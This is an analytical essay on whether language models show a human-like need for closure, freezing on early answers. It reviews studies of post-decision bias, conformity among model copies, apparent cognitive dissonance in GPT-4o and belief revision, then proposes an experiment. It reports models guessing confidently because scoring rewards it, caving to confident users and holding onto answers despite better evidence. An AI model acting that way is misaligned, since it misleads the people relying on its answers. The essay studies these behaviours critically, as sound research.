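Stocker and Simoncelli propose that after someone answers that moving dots are drifting right rather than left, they estimate the angle as if leftward motion were impossible. Suppose the dots seem to drift 2 degrees to the right, the typical error is 10 degrees, and all angles are equally likely beforehand. The best estimate is 2 degrees, but it rises to nearly 9 degrees if the observer rules out every leftward angle. This bias comes from treating a probable answer as certain, so it doesn't require a wish to defend the answer.

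Applied literally to a diagnosis, this rule predicts complete lock-in, because Bayes' rule can never lower a probability of 1. A milder version fits the models better. In the earlier example, the model was 80% confident in A and should have dropped to 33% after an 8-to-1 clue for B, but still reported 70%. If writing "A" had raised its confidence from 80% to 95%, or odds of 19 to 1, the same clue would have left odds of about 2.4 to 1, which is 70%. The model would have weighed the late clue correctly and still seemed frozen. This resembles the result for Gemma, where a visible answer worked like extra evidence.

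Stocker and Simoncelli give two reasons why people might do this. It keeps their view of the world stable, and they no longer have to store and update the alternatives. The second reason doesn't carry over directly to a language model, which still processes the earlier evidence after it has answered. It could apply to an agent that replaces its record with a short summary, since the summary may include the conclusion but not the alternatives.

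*Post-decision biases reveal a self-consistency principle in perceptual inference* (Luu and Stocker, 2018) reports three further experiments on judgements of orientation that support the proposal. The bias may not require people to make the decision themselves. *Choice-dependent Perceptual Biases* (Luu and Stocker, 2016) could explain some of its results by assuming that people relied on a decision outcome the experimenter had given them. Treating an answer as certain is reasonable if the experimenter guarantees it, so the error lies in treating one's own guess as certain too.

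Models may also imitate people. Wang and Koch argue that the patterns of resistance they found are "inherited rather than rational". In one of their experiments, a model gave its view on a moral dilemma, read arguments from three other copies of itself, and answered again. For five of the seven models, average confidence in the original view did not fall when two copies opposed it and one supported it, and three of these five gained more confidence in this condition than in any other. GPT-4o's probability for its original answer rose by 0.27 with one supporter and two opponents, but by only 0.13 when all three copies supported it.

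An ideal observer would have no obvious reason to gain more confidence from mixed support than from unanimous support. Imitation of people is a natural but incomplete explanation for models that do. People in classic conformity experiments also resist a majority more easily when they have an ally, but Phi-4 and Qwen 2.5, which also learned from human writing, lost confidence steadily as opponents replaced supporters.

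Finally, training can reward definite answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares a model to a student taking an exam that gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. Under this scoring, a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty, so developers who select for high scores will favour the one that guesses.

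Language models would give some false answers even without exams of this kind. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model trained only to predict text will make errors on facts with no pattern to learn, such as birthdays, even if every statement in the training text is true. If a fifth of the birthdays appear only once in that text, the model should be expected to get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

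The way developers score models explains why models answer too soon but not why they keep the answer. If the conversation continued and the exam counted only the final response, the same scoring would reward switching to a better answer. Models may therefore seize on an early answer because of how developers score them, and freeze on it because of what is in their context. Kruglanski's theory attributes both tendencies to one need, so separate causes would count against applying it to models, even if both behaviours were common.

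### Whether training rewards are stakes

One reply is that a model does have something at stake, because its training rewarded some answers and penalised others. *Resist and Update* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) takes up the familiar complaint that models cave in to confident users yet fail to revise their answers when real evidence arrives, and calls this a failure of internal incentive compatibility. Economists call an arrangement incentive compatible when honest reporting is the best policy.

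The reply confuses having been shaped by penalties with facing them. A student who guesses in an exam faces a penalty, because they may fail. During a model's training, a low score leads the developer's software to adjust the model's parameters so that similar answers become less likely. Once the model is in use, its parameters are normally fixed. If it gives someone a wrong diagnosis, the patient and the developer may suffer, but nothing has to happen to the model.

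A desire can outlast the hardship that produced it. People probably like sugar because their ancestors often went hungry, and they want it even when food is plentiful. Past dangers can also produce reflexes, such as blinking when something approaches the eye, which don't require wanting anything. A model's history of rewards is compatible with either a desire or a reflex, so it doesn't prove that the model wants closure.

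A more useful question is whether a model's behaviour changes with the current penalty for error. Suppose the prompt states that a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses three. A model that maximised its score would answer only when it was more than 75% confident, because at that level three gains balance one loss. If the penalty were one point, the threshold would be 50%. A model that guessed equally often under both rules would be following a habit from training. One that adjusted correctly would be responding to the stated penalty, though it could do so without caring about points.

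Kalai and colleagues observe that people learn outside school the value of admitting uncertainty, while developers mostly judge models by exams. Better scoring could therefore change what models do without giving them anything to lose.

### Cognitive dissonance in GPT-4o

Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort people are thought to feel when their actions conflict with their beliefs. In a standard experiment, people write an essay against their own view, and their view then shifts towards what they wrote. The shift is supposedly larger when they believe they chose to write the essay, because they can't explain it by saying they were told to.

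In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or a control essay about the normal distribution, and then rate Putin on four questions. They told it to ignore the essay and rely on its broad knowledge, but its ratings still moved strongly toward the position it had argued.

This could have happened just because the essay was in the context, so Lehr and colleagues ran 900 more trials. In half, they told GPT-4o that it could freely choose which essay to write but that one kind would be more useful to them. In the other half, they told it which essay to write.

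| Essay | Ordered | "Freely chosen" |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Control | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

*Average rating of Putin, in standard deviations from the overall average. Results from Lehr and colleagues.*

The gap between the two kinds of essay was 1.76 standard deviations when GPT-4o followed an order and 2.32 when it supposedly had a choice, so about three-quarters of the larger gap appeared without any choice. Lehr and colleagues acknowledge that this is unusual for people and may come from the context. They attribute the increase to something like human consistency and conclude that GPT-4o has a functional analogue of a self. Essay quality doesn't seem to explain the increase, which remained after they controlled for Claude 3.5's ratings of the essays.

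The reported effects are far larger than those in people, but the comparison is misleading. Effect size was measured as the difference between groups divided by the variation within each group. Human participants arrive with different opinions, whereas every response here came from the same model, so the variation was probably much smaller.

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, repeated the first study three times and varied who supplied the essay. GPT-4o's ratings shifted toward the essay's position whether the model had written it or the user had pasted it in. Dissonance should arise only from one's own essay, so the basic shift doesn't seem to require it. They add that everything a model does depends on its context, so calling the shift a context effect doesn't compete with other explanations. It is still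 unclear why this context has this effect.

Their experiments didn't include the choice between essays, so they don't explain the most interesting result. They argue that models often react to small differences in wording. This is plausible, since adding "your" changed how often some of Wang and Koch's models adopted a planted position. A fairer test would use several versions of the choice and order prompts. It could also offer GPT-4o the choice and then replace its essay with someone else's, labelled as such. If the extra shift remained, it would come from the wording about choice rather than from having chosen.

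In *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr and colleagues say that new data answer the criticism, and that they claimed only that GPT-4o mimics dissonance, not that it is sentient. The effect is also in doubt in people. *When Replication Fails* (2024) discusses a multi-laboratory attempt to repeat the essay experiment with human participants. If the effect of choice is unreliable in people, finding it in GPT-4o is weaker evidence of a human-like mechanism, though the model could still have learned the pattern from descriptions of the theory.

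Dissonance concerns a conflict between an action and a belief, and gives a person a reason to favour one particular conclusion, whereas a need for closure is a desire for any definite answer. Even a clear case of dissonance in GPT-4o wouldn't show a need for closure.

### How models respond to conflicting claims

Qi and Lerman (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, use "dissonance resolution" more loosely, for what a model does when new information contradicts its earlier answer. Four models rated their agreement with 12 health claims on a seven-point scale. Each then saw its own rating and reasoning beside a contrary claim. The source ranged from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization, and the evidence from a study of 24 people to a large, replicated trial. Qi and Lerman scored each response as follows:

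trust elasticity = points moved towards the contrary claim ÷ (source level × evidence level)

Both levels run from 1 to 4. The score is positive if the model moved towards the contrary claim and negative if it became more extreme in its original view. The negative result, called backfire, would be the best sign of a dissonance-like defence.

The models hardly moved towards clearly false claims, such as that vaccines cause autism, but moved substantially on overstated or absolute ones. The main analysis found no consistent backfire, but the appendix describes strong backfire, including a score of −6 for Llama 3.3 70B on stretching before exercise after the weakest evidence (a tiny study) from the weakest source (a Reddit user). Backfire of that size is impossible, because a six-point move spans the whole scale. The average score for the same claim was positive, so the minus sign is almost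 certainly a mistake. Llama apparently abandoned a firm view in response to weak evidence, which is the opposite of freezing.

The formula can hide how little the quality of the evidence mattered. On the claim that walking more than about 7,500 steps a day brings no extra benefit, Grok-3's scores for the Reddit user fell from 2.00 to 0.50 as the evidence improved. Multiplying each score by its evidence level gives the same two-point shift every time. The evidence was also sometimes vague. For example, a trial that finds a "causal link" between stretching and athletic performance could mean that stretching helps or that it hurts.

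The study did not measure discomfort or a drive to remove it. Qi and Lerman found that larger shifts were correlated with greater miscalibration in Qwen3.5 9B and with larger changes in uncertainty in Llama, but the correlations were only 0.18 and 0.19, accounting for about 3 to 4% of the variation. They showed every model its earlier answer, so the experiment can't separate the effect of having taken a position from the effect of the new information. They also switched off Qwen's reasoning mode, and leaving it on might have made the model's revisions more sensible.

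### An experiment to separate the accounts

A better experiment would vary how hard the text is to process, whether the model has a basis for its first answer, and who supposedly gave that answer. Researchers could invent a machine with two equally likely faults, so that no model could know from training which fault it has.

In half the trials, the model gets a manual and a reading that favours A by 4 to 1. In the other half it gets neither, so its first answer is a guess. The researchers continue only with the trials in which it says A. They start a new context that repeats any manual and reading, and present the answer A as the model's own, as another system's, or not at all. They say that both systems are equally accurate and saw the same information. The model then receives a report that favours B by 8 to 1. An ideal observer's probability for A should end at 33% with the manual and 11%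 without it, whoever gave the first answer. In other trials the report favours A, to detect models that follow whatever comes last.

The version meant to be harder to process mixes irrelevant sentences into the text. The easier version puts the same sentences in a separate block that the model can ignore.

| Account | Harder text, with manual | Harder text, no manual | Answer labelled as the model's own |
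|---|---|---|---|
| Need for closure | Less revision | More revision | Less revision, especially with harder text |
| Limited capacity | Depends on which text is harder | Less revision if the report is harder | No effect |
| Conditioning on visible text | Less revision | Less revision | No effect beyond seeing the answer |
| Committing to stay consistent | Same or less revision | Same or less revision, even after a guess | Less revision if the model accepts the answer as settled |
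| Imitation of people | Little effect unless the prompt mentions pressure | Little effect unless the prompt mentions pressure | Less revision, even if the label is false |
| Rewards for definite answers | No clear effect | No clear effect, but more guessing at the start | No effect |

*What each account predicts about revision after the report.*

The two middle columns matter most because only a need for closure clearly predicts that they will change in opposite directions. Suppose models change 60% of their answers with the manual and 75% without it. If harder text lowered the first figure to 45% and raised the second to 90%, the result would be a crossover. If it lowered both by 15 points, it would have made models less responsive in general.

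Limited capacity could produce part of this result if the irrelevant sentences hid only one piece of evidence. Hiding the manual's reading should make a model easier to persuade, while hiding the report should make it harder to persuade. The researchers should therefore put the irrelevant sentences around the manual in some trials and around the report in others. A need for closure predicts the same crossover in both sets of trials.

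Researchers could test for imitation by keeping the text easy to read but telling the model that it is working in a noisy office with a deadline. If this description produced the crossover and the harder text did not, the model would be imitating how people behave under pressure. Researchers could also measure how much of the early guessing comes from scoring by announcing different penalties for wrong answers. Several accounts may be partly right, so the sizes of these effects matter more than whether each one differs from zero.

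If the crossover appeared with harder text, models would behave as the theory predicts. Researchers could then look for a hidden state that rises as the irrelevant sentences are added and falls once the model has answered. Reducing that state should make a model slower to accept a first answer and quicker to give it up. If reducing it changed only one of these tendencies, the state would not do what Kruglanski says the need for closure does.

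Testing whether a model wants closure would require a different trial, in which the model could give up points after the task ended to learn which fault the machine had. By then, the answer could no longer improve its score. A person who dislikes open questions might well make that trade. If a model did so consistently, without being told to be curious and without a similar tendency to give up points for useless information, its behavior would be harder to explain by scoring or limited capacity, though it might still be imitating people who like to know how things turned out.
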